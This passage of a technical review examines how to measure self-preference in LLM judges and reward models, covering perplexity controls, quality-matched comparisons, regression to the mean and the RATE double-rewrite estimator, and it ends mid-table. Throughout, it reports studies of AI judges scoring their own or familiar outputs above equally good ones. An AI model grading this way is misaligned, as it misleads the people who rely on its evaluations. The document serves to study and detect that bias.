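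Differences in correctness cannot explain this trend, because the measure treats right and wrong solutions separately. But a judge's own solutions tend to fall in the low-perplexity groups, so a judge that favoured its own work for some other reason could produce the same trend. Errors may also be harder to spot in a smoothly written solution.

### Bias that remains at similar perplexity

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins studied judges that answer yes or no to a list of criteria. They measured how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers, so the ratio is 1 if there is no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the criteria are tests that a computer can run. As a judge, GPT-5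 marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed, a ratio of 20.

They also sorted the answers into quarters by perplexity for nine open-weight judges, which don't include GPT-5. The overall ratios in the most predictable quarter were as follows.

| Benchmark | How the benchmark decides whether a criterion is met | Ratio | 95% interval |
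|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Running the code | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | Majority vote of five judges | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (simple instructions, such as using no commas) | A program | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

The HealthBench ratio is small. A judge that wrongly credited 30% of other models' failures would credit about 31% of its own. The ratio may be too low, since the five voting judges include relatives of the judges under test. The LiveCodeBench ratio is larger, but each quarter of the answers covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in the same quarter. Narrower groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer answers. Judges' own answers were already rare in the less predictable quarters, and the ratio in the third quarter on LiveCodeBench was 17.63, with an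 interval from 0 to 44.

Translation provides another test, because a well-translated answer can be less familiar without being worse. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. A judge saw a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, and was told to ignore the language. Most judges favoured the English answer.

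Zhou and colleagues tested whether perplexity explained this. An answer taken from the dataset can have high perplexity simply because the judge would have phrased it differently, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the style of the judge's own response and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. Perplexity correlated with preference at about −0.3 to −0.4. They then fitted one regression of preference on perplexity alone and another that also included language. Language explained additional variation, a lot for Yoruba and little for Chinese.

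Errors in measuring perplexity could create such a result, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that familiarity explains the whole preference, at 1 point of log-odds per unit, and that Yoruba answers are 2 units less familiar than English ones, which makes the gap between them 2 points. If half the variation in measured perplexity within each language is noise, the regression estimates perplexity's coefficient at half its true size. It then attributes 1 point of the gap to language, which has no effect of its own. Noise may well be worst for Yoruba, where some of the judges performed little better than chance.

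### When perplexity carries quality

Perplexity can also predict scores because better answers are more predictable. Let P be log-perplexity and Q quality, both with variance 1, and suppose

P = −0.5Q + e,

where e is unrelated to quality. Through the confounding described earlier, an unbiased judge, with S = Q, then has a slope of −0.5 on P.

An auditor who took this slope for bias might try to remove it by adding 0.5P to every score. The adjusted score would be 0.75Q + 0.5e, and its correlation with quality would fall from 1 to 0.87.

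Adding human ratings to the regression helps only to the extent that they are accurate. If each rating equals Q plus independent noise of variance 1, the slope on perplexity shrinks from −0.5 to −0.29. The judge is still unbiased, and the remaining slope comes entirely from the part of quality that the ratings don't capture.

Noise also affects Wataoka and colleagues' comparison between judges and voters. Suppose the more predictable answer is really better in 70% of a group of pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will choose the predictable one 70% of the time. Voters who make mistakes in 20% of pairs will choose it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The judge's choices correlate more strongly with perplexity than the voters' do, but only because the judge makes fewer mistakes. This explanation is unlikely for a weak judge such as Vicuna-7B but more plausible for a strong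 one.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found some evidence that more predictable stories tend to be better, even without raising the sampling temperature. They paired ordinary stories by the same model that happened to differ in predictability, and read the four pairs with the widest gaps. Of the four less predictable stories, two scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence, and the other two scored 4 and 4.5. Including the high-temperature pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, though eight pairs are too few to estimate a correlation.

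### When perplexity carries part of the bias

If an auditor wants to know how much a judge favours its own answers for any reason other than quality, familiarity is part of the effect, because writing an answer makes it more predictable to the judge, which may raise its score. Suppose writing an answer makes it 2 units more familiar to the judge, each unit adds 0.3 to the score, and the judge adds another 0.2 to its own answers for other reasons. The total self-preference is 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Comparing equally familiar answers gives only 0.2, which understates the total by a factor of four.

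The same issue arises with family preference, the extra support a judge gives to models from its own developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that adjusting for likelihood reduced this preference by 61%, but they do not interpret the reduction as the share of the preference that familiarity causes.

The adjusted figure can be wrong even for an auditor who wants only the remaining 0.2. A judge's own answer is predictable to the judge partly because the judge wrote it. If another model's answer is equally predictable, something else must have made it so, possibly higher quality. In that case, the other model's answers will be better on average at equal perplexity.

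To see the size of this effect, let A be 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for others, and suppose

P = −0.5Q − A + e.

Average quality is the same in both groups, the variances of Q and e are as before, and the judge is again unbiased, with S = Q. A regression of S on P and A gives a coefficient of −0.5 for perplexity and −0.5 for authorship, so the judge appears to penalise its own work. If the judge added 0.5 to the scores of its own answers, the authorship coefficient would be zero and the regression would show no self-preference.

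Wataoka and colleagues found that authorship made little difference at equal perplexity, but this could be the result of such a cancellation. The excess that Pombal and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain this way, because the error would usually make self-preference look smaller. However, their wide perplexity groups would exaggerate it, and it is not possible to tell from their figures which error is larger.

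### Familiarity that perplexity misses

Perplexity averages over every token, so it is a poor measure of familiarity with an answer's plan or ideas. Suppose a judge would open with a disclaimer 90% of the time and with a direct answer 5% of the time. The log-probability of the direct opening is then ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.9 nats lower. The rest of the answer may be equally predictable after either opening. If so, the difference over 300 tokens averages 0.01 nats per token, and the direct answer's perplexity is about 1% higher. A judge could therefore strongly prefer disclaimers, and an auditor comparing perplexities would barely detect it.

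GPT-4's choice of its own list of blue items may be an example. Wataoka and colleagues looked at individual cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the voters and often found differences in approach, such as whether an answer stated its premises first, rather than clear factual errors. An answer could also make the judge's usual argument in unusual words, so that its perplexity would be high even though its ideas were familiar.

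Pombal and colleagues found a larger contrast when they asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own answers and 0.72 when they did not. Recognition may depend on familiar structure as well as wording. Some of a judge's preference may not come from the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that scores for identical texts shift when a label attributes them to the judge or to another model.

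### Adjusting for the whole text

An auditor might try to solve these problems by adjusting for much more than perplexity. A language model can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its topic, structure and style. The auditor could then compare the judge's own answers with other authors' answers that have similar embeddings, to try to hold everything relevant fixed. This comparison is impossible if the embeddings also reveal who wrote each answer, because no other author's answers will then have embeddings similar to the judge's.

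Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into a mild form of this problem. Each of their main pairs compared stories from two stages of a model's training, and models wrote more predictably after training. For one judge asked which story was more creative, adding the difference in stage to the regression changed the slope on surprise from −0.054 to +0.079, though both intervals included zero. Surprise and stage were so closely related that the data could not separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

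Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show how severe the problem becomes with richer representations. They study the effect of a property of a text, such as positive wording, on its readers. In an audit, the property could be authorship. Let p be the probability that the judge wrote an answer, given its embedding. A comparison needs answers for which p is well away from 0 and 1. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when guessing the author from the embedding, which is the average of min(p, 1 − p). For any margin a between 0 and 0.5,

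P(a ≤ p ≤ 1 − a) ≤ R / a.

Every answer inside the margin contributes at least a to the average, so R is at least a times the share of such answers. For example, if a classifier can identify the judge's answers with 1% error, at most 10% of answers have a p between 0.1 and 0.9. If it makes no errors, no answers fall in that range, and collecting more data of the same kind will not add any.

To fix this, Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the property before building the representation. They tested this in simulations with topic models, which describe a document by its mixture of topics. With the full text, 99.98% of documents had a p below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting the defining words reduced this to 1.7%. They also tried LEACE, a method that erases all the information in a representation from which a linear model could predict the property. Hardly any documents then had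 an extreme p, but the estimated effect was off by 0.11, the same error as with no adjustment. This happened because confounders also help to predict the property, so LEACE had erased them too. When they instead deleted the defining words and ran a regression on the remaining topics, the error was about 0.01, on a true effect of 0.5.

Deletion requires a list of words that define the property, and no such list exists for familiarity because every token contributes to perplexity. For a given prompt and model, the text fully determines perplexity, so if embeddings captured the full text, two answers with the same embedding would also have the same perplexity. Deletion works better for narrower questions, such as whether a judge favours disclaimers. An auditor could embed each answer without its disclaimer, then compare the judge's scores for similar answers with and without one. Even then,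 some confounding may remain. In a simulation based on Amazon reviews, hiding the positive and negative words from a language model during training reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.10 when confounding was strong.

### What a perplexity control can report

Researchers can use a perplexity control to describe how much a judge's preference for its own answers changes after adjustment in a particular set of answers. They should state which model supplied the probabilities and whether these were conditioned on the prompt. They should also give the number of the judge's own answers at each perplexity level and leave out levels with almost none.

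If the preference disappears after adjustment, familiarity and quality are both possible explanations, and a real bias and a difference in quality may have cancelled out. If the preference remains, the measured perplexity does not account for it, though a better measure might. Neither result gives the causal effect of familiarity. Two-stage least squares could estimate that effect by using only the variation in familiarity produced by an instrument, but the instrument must be valid.

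An auditor can also calculate how strongly quality would have to correlate with predictability to explain a slope without any bias. Suppose that scores, quality and log-perplexity all have variance 1, and that the judge's scores have a slope of −0.2 on log-perplexity and a correlation of 0.8 with quality. A correlation of −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25 between quality and log-perplexity would then be enough. The auditor can use anchor labels to estimate whether a correlation of that size is realistic for the texts in question. With 100 labelled answers, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.1, and errors in the labels would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

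## Comparing the judge's own answers with answers of matched quality

A perplexity control compares answers that are equally familiar to the judge. An auditor can also compare the judge's own answers with others that are equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs above others that human annotators consider equal in quality. Without human annotators, the auditor needs another way to establish that two answers are equally good.

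### Checking votes against an answer key

On some tasks, an answer key is enough to judge the quality of answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had judges compare their own answers with other models' answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They call a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer is objectively better and harmful if it is worse.

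Stronger models voted for their own answers more often, mostly legitimately. But they were also more likely than weak models to vote for their own answer when it was the worse one. These findings are compatible. Suppose a strong judge's answer is better on 90% of questions, and it votes for its own answer on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. It then votes for itself 91.5% of the time, and only 7% of those votes are harmful. Now suppose a weak judge's answer is better on 30% of questions, and it votes for its own answer on 80% of those and 40% of the rest. It then votes for itself 52% of the time, and more than half of those votes are harmful.

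The harmful rate (60% for the strong judge and 40% for the weak one) comes only from questions where the judge did worse than its opponent, and a judge is probably bad at grading those. If a model calculates 17 × 6 as 92, it may well reject a solution that ends in 102, whoever wrote it. Its vote for 92 then results from an arithmetic mistake and is weak evidence about familiarity.

### Using a panel as the answer key

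Open-ended tasks have no key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that this panel gives them. If σ(z) is the Bradley–Terry win probability for a gap of z, the score estimates

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)],

where δ is the real difference in quality and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer.

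Subtracting the panel's win rate from the judge's can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, and the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers. Without the panel, comparing Qwen's figure with the 50.0% that Llama gave the same answers would suggest slight self-preference by one judge or the other.

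Chen and colleagues compared the panel with people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, but the panel and people agreed on only 74 pairs. If they had voted independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 54. The panel is therefore better at estimating an average win rate than at deciding which of two particular answers is better.

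The DBG score also depends on the opponent. A bias of 0.5 raises the win rate a judge gives its own answers from 50% to 62% if the two models are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if the quality gap δ is 3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a DBG score of 0.6 points, but the panel gave its answers 92.4% of the wins, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6.

A larger problem is that the DBG score isolates self-preference only if the judge responds to quality as strongly as the panel does. A judge that flips a coin has no bias, but if the panel prefers its opponent's answer 92% of the time, its score is 50 − 8 = 42 points. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, both against Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but the scores could also differ because larger models are better judges.

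### Replacing the judge's answer with another inferior one

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues test this alternative. They take questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or a panel. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its votes for its own inferior answers reflect poor judgment in general.

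Let s(x, A, R) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over reference R on question x, averaged over both orders of presentation. For each question, they compute

Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, R) − s(x, substitute, R),

using the average over substitutes if there are several. For example, a judge might give its own wrong answer 0.45 and two other wrong answers 0.40 and 0.44, so Δ is 0.03. A paired t-test then divides the mean of Δ by its standard error, to test whether the mean is above zero.

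They applied this to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier studies and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The results varied widely between judges and tasks.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over substitutes, in points | Inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
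| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the very high DBG score, voted for inferior answers about half the time whether or not it had written them, much like the coin-flipping judge. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own inferior answers much more often than for inferior answers it had not written, but it showed no such excess in mathematics.

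*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, as published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes its main result inconsistently. The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the evaluator's uncertainty, which leaves the 10.4% given in the conclusion. The abstract instead applies the 89.6% to the examples that remain statistically significant, which would nearly reverse the meaning. A lay summary on the conference's website describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances with no sign of self-preference.

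The full results table supports the introduction. It lists the percentage by which the control reduced self-preference for each judge and task, and these percentages average 89.6% without the four rows for news summaries, or 93.5% with them. This unweighted average counts Qwen2.5-72B's 20 mathematics answers as much as Llama-3.1-8B's 2,038 AlpacaEval answers. It also lets reductions of more than 100%, where judges preferred the substitutes, offset cases where judges kept a large excess preference for their own answers. That excess is statistically significant in 28 of the 54 rows, so the large average reduction does not mean that self-preference is rare.

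Some details in the text also differ from the table. Five of eleven judges have no excess on MATH500 according to the text, but seven do in the table. Llama-3.1-8B's excess on AlpacaEval is 3.2 points in the text and 6.8 in the table.

### What the substitutes control for

Comparing against substitutes removes the effect of anything that would make the judge vote for an inferior answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues think this is mostly uncertainty. As evidence, they report that the entropy of a judge's votes, a measure of how evenly they are split, is similar for its own answers and for substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy is a weak test for bias here, because a judge that votes for substitutes 45% of the time and for its own answers 55% of the time has the same entropy in both cases.

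The control could also remove some of the effect of a preference for familiar text. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds for each unit of familiarity, and that its own answers are 2 units more familiar than the reference while the substitutes are 1.6 units more familiar. Familiarity then adds 1.0 to the judge's own answers and 0.8 to the substitutes, a difference of only 0.2. The design measures how much more a judge favours its own answers than other models' answers of similar quality, and this difference can be small even when familiarity has a large effect. Excluding substitutes written by models in the judge's own family made little difference to the results, but models from different developers may also write alike.

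The judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it rates the conclusion as correct, as in the example of 17 × 6. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over mathematics, programming and multiple choice, the excess stayed at 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 13 to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama-3.3-70B. Because both answers reach the same conclusion, the conclusion can't explain these preferences, but clarity still could.

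The control also complicates the claim that reasoning reduces the bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges that reasoned before voting had lower harmful rates, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. On MMLU, asking for reasoning made four of five judges vote more often for their own inferior answers, but it lowered the excess over substitutes for all five. On MATH500, the excess rose for three judges, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it went from 9 to 19 points. These comparisons are rough because the runs with reasoning used many more answers.

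Another experiment had judges rate selections instead of generated text, because style and quality are hard to separate in text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection. After controlling for the selection's quality and the judge's severity, judges rated their own selections slightly lower than those of others.

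### Pairs that two benchmark judges score alike

Yang and colleagues match answers by numerical score, which is finer than sorting them into better or worse. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question count as equal in quality if their average scores differ by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommend tying a bag of vinegar around a showerhead, and their answers score 9.25 and 9.375.

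The two benchmark judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.658. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal.

To check the scores, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of indistinguishable quality. Yang and colleagues chose mostly answers with close scores to make the task hard. For 79.8% of pairs, the experts' groups matched the scores on whether the two answers were equal in quality. This figure includes pairs that were unequal by both measures, so it isn't the share of matched pairs that the experts considered equal. It also doesn't show whether the disagreements tended to favour particular models, which matters more for measuring bias.

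Each model then judged its own answers against the matched ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline rate, which they measured by having the judge compare two other models' answers, both matched to its own. In each of these comparisons, they designated one answer as the target and recorded how often the judge chose it in both orders.

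| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Results for individual task types are less dependable. For text generation, one table gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking a difference of 0.86 and another gives 0.336.

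A judge that picks at random would show little bias, so Yang and colleagues also tested each model on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Kimi-K2-Thinking chose the higher-scoring answer only 51% of the time, which makes its negative result hard to interpret. LongCat chose it 87% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 84% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove a judge's general preferences for length and style, although they say it does. The baseline includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once. When the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, it picks the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences, and can never exceed 0.5.

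A judge that always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers would choose its own every time. Its baseline would be 0.5, so its measured self-preference would be 0.5, even though it ignores authorship. If it wrote the shortest answers, the result would be −0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could therefore reflect a preference for a style other than its own.

An auditor could check this by asking other judges to compare the same pairs. If they chose LongCat's answers as often as LongCat did, the answers would have some general appeal that the benchmark scores don't measure. Some of the data already exists, because LongCat's answers appear in the other judges' baselines. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* makes a similar comparison with medical answers and shows that scores and rankings can give different results. On a scale of 0 to 5, one judge, Terra, scored its own answers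 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Terra was a severe grader, so its preference for its own answers showed up in its rankings but not in the difference in scores.

### Regression to the mean

All these designs assume that answers with the same result or score are equally good. If scores contain random errors, that assumption fails whenever the groups being compared differ in average quality.

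Suppose the judge's own answers average 7 in quality and other models' answers average 6, and an auditor matches answers that both scored 6.5. For the judge, 6.5 is a low score, so the errors were probably unfavourable and the answer is probably better than its score. For the other models, 6.5 is a high score, and the answer is probably worse than it looks. If the scores have a reliability r, the share of their variation within each group that reflects real quality, the expected quality is

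group mean + r · (score − group mean).

With r = 0.6, this gives 7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 6.7 for the judge's answer and 6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 6.3 for the other. The matched answers still differ by 0.4. In general, the remaining difference is (1 − r) times the difference between the group means. If each point of quality adds 1 to the log-odds of being chosen, an unbiased judge would choose its own answer 60% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly report a bias.

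A stricter match doesn't help, because the answers in this example already have identical scores. When Yang and colleagues varied their threshold from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's self-preference went from 0.336 to 0.266 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from −0.214 to −0.196. So the choice of 0.25 matters little, but the results would look much the same if the scores were unreliable.

The correlation between the benchmark judges' scores, 0.658, roughly indicates the size of the problem. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging two judges gives a reliability of 2 × 0.658 / 1.658, or 0.79. At that reliability, a model whose answers averaged one point better than its rivals' would keep an advantage of 0.2 points after matching. The reliability within one model's answers is probably lower, because part of the correlation comes from large differences between weak and strong models.

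An advantage of 0.2 points is too small to explain LongCat's result. LongCat chose the better answer in 87% of pairs at least 2.5 points apart, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.9, or at most 0.76 per point. At that rate, an advantage of 0.2 points would make it choose its own answer about 54% of the time. If LongCat was as consistent in these comparisons as in the baseline, about 85% of its consistent choices were for its own answer. Regression to the mean should also make models with better answers appear to favour themselves, but Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between average quality and self-preference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of the better answers but had the most negative self-preference result.

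The problem may be worse for the substitutes used by Roytburg and colleagues, because the label "wrong" covers both near misses and nonsense. When a strong model fails a question, weaker models have usually failed it too, and their answers may be worse. A strong judge could then be right to prefer its own wrong answer. A weak judge has the opposite problem, since some of its substitutes come from better models. On MMLU, the excess was 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B and −13 for Llama-3.2-3B, which fits this pattern. GPT-4's −23 on news summaries may also fit, since its substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

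Roytburg and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.85, with the points close to the line of equality. This shows that the models were similar in overall ability, but not that their failures were equally bad. In a more direct test, they kept only substitutes from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. They describe the results as consistent with the main analysis. However, the estimate changed sign for three of the eleven judges, and the excess shrank for the strong judges that had shown one:

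| Judge | Excess with all substitutes | Excess with the two closest models | Standard error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 points | 7.9 points | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 points | 3.9 points | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 points | 2.1 points | 3.2 |

Differences in quality therefore seem to explain some of the original excess. Qwen2.5-72B's remaining excess is about two standard errors above zero, while the other two excesses could be due to chance.

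An auditor who knows the reliability can match answers on expected quality instead of the raw score. In the example above, the judge's own answer with a score of 6.5 has an expected quality of 6.7. Another model's answer needs a score of 7.17 to have the same expected quality, so the auditor should compare those two. The auditor could estimate the reliability by having several judges score the same answers, but only if the judges' errors are independent.

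### When the benchmark judges share the bias

If the benchmark judges also favour familiar text, their scores may agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a benchmark score is Q + aF and the tested judge's score is Q + bF, where Q is real quality and F is familiarity, assumed to be the same for all the judges. If two answers have equal benchmark scores but one is 1 unit more familiar, its quality must be lower by a, and the tested judge scores it b − a higher. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the auditor reports a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If a and b are equal, the auditor reports no bias, however large both are. If the benchmark judges have the stronger bias, the tested judge appears to be biased against familiar text.

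Chen and colleagues assume that each panel member's bias is small or that the biases average out to about zero. Adding judges reduces errors that differ between them, but not a preference they all share. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the judges did not write the answer. The panel's agreement with people is somewhat reassuring, but people may prefer familiar text too.

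Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to the benchmark judges and may depend on those judges' habits. They say they excluded models from the benchmark judges' families, but two of the twenty tested models are Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the benchmark judges. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, those answers are actually worse than the ones they were matched with, and the measured self-preference of 0.18 and 0.15 for the two Gemma models is too low.

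Replacing one benchmark judge with a model from another developer and repeating the matching would show how much the result depends on that judge. A stable result would rule out a preference specific to one developer's models, but not one that all the benchmark judges share.

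## Rewriting each answer twice

An auditor who doubts the benchmark judges can do without quality scores by rewriting an answer to change one attribute and comparing the evaluator's scores for the two versions. The paired Moon answers worked this way, but researchers assembled them from fixed statements. For ordinary answers, a language model usually has to do the rewriting, and it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these extra changes by having the model rewrite its own rewrite.

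### Why one rewrite misleads

If long answers tend to be more helpful, an auditor can't tell whether a reward model favours length just by subtracting the average reward of the short answers from that of the long ones. The difference may reflect quality as well as length.

Comparing each answer with a shorter or longer version of itself removes this confounding but introduces a new error. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the chosen attribute, yet it also corrected spelling, removed HTML tags and made the tone slightly more formal. One answer about computer games began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", with no capital letter. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, and the reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened the new version, the reward fell only to 0.147, so most of the rise apparently came from something other than length.

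### The double-rewrite estimator

Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that sets W to w, and let R be the reward. If the answer starts with W = 1, the model removes the attribute and then puts it back. The estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If the answer starts with W = 0, the model adds the attribute and then removes it, and the estimate is

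R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Whether or not the original answer had the attribute, the auditor subtracts the reward for the rewrite without it from the reward for the rewrite with it, and never uses the original's reward. Both rewrites have corrected spelling and tidy formatting, so these changes should cancel. Averaging the differences for answers that originally had the attribute gives the effect in that group, and averaging the differences for the other answers gives the effect in theirs. The overall effect weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

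Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite changed the opening to "Great to see some" and also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It was great" without the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Another review, which began with "My" and had no typos, received −5.2 originally, −5.2 after the first rewrite and −5.1 after the second.

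| Estimated effect of starting with a vowel | First review | Second review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −1.0 |
| Two rewrites | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

Comparing the two originals directly gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Across all the reviews, the direct comparison and the single rewrite gave more negative estimates as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

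### What the theorem assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic) and features ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). The first assumption is that ξ adds to the reward separately:

R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ).

The second is that every rewrite draws its new ξ from the same distribution, whichever direction the rewrite goes and whatever the starting text looked like. The average of g(ξ) is then some constant m for both versions, and the expected difference is

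[f(1, Z) + m] − [f(0, Z) + m] = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z),

which is the effect of the attribute.

The first assumption fails if, for example, extra length adds 0.2 to the reward of a plain answer but 0.5 to the reward of a well-formatted one. If the original answers are plain and GPT-4o formats everything it rewrites, the estimated effect of length will be 0.5, although the effect on the original answers is 0.2.

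The second fails if off-target changes depend on direction. Suppose they change the reward by e₁ when the model adds the attribute and by e₀ when the model removes it. The estimate is then the true effect plus e₁ − e₀. A difference in quality causes the same kind of error in the paired Bradley–Terry design.

Some rewrites also destroy content that a second rewrite can't restore. One answer in the helpfulness data described treatment options for anxiety. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o no longer had the original content and requested more details about the pills. The reward was 0.164 for the original answer, 0.047 for the first rewrite and 0.040 for the second. The first rewrite lowered the reward by 0.117, but the double-rewrite estimate for this answer is −0.007, as if helpfulness slightly lowered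 the reward.

### Length bias in real reward models

In a second test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a film review is, so a review's length should hardly affect its score. They selected sets of about 9,100 reviews. In the first set, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last set, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

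The direct comparison changed greatly with the mix of reviews. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became more negative as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. A rewriter that made positive reviews slightly more positive and negative ones slightly more negative would produce this drift. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

For several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates were much smaller than the direct comparisons for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from comparing different answers. One of the models was built to correct biases in another, including its length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, it improved less than the direct comparison implied, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

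Reber and colleagues also list the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from one of the length experiments. Comparing these answers directly gives a length effect of 0.014. Rewriting them gives the following averages.

| Estimated effect of length | Four short originals | Four long originals | All eight |
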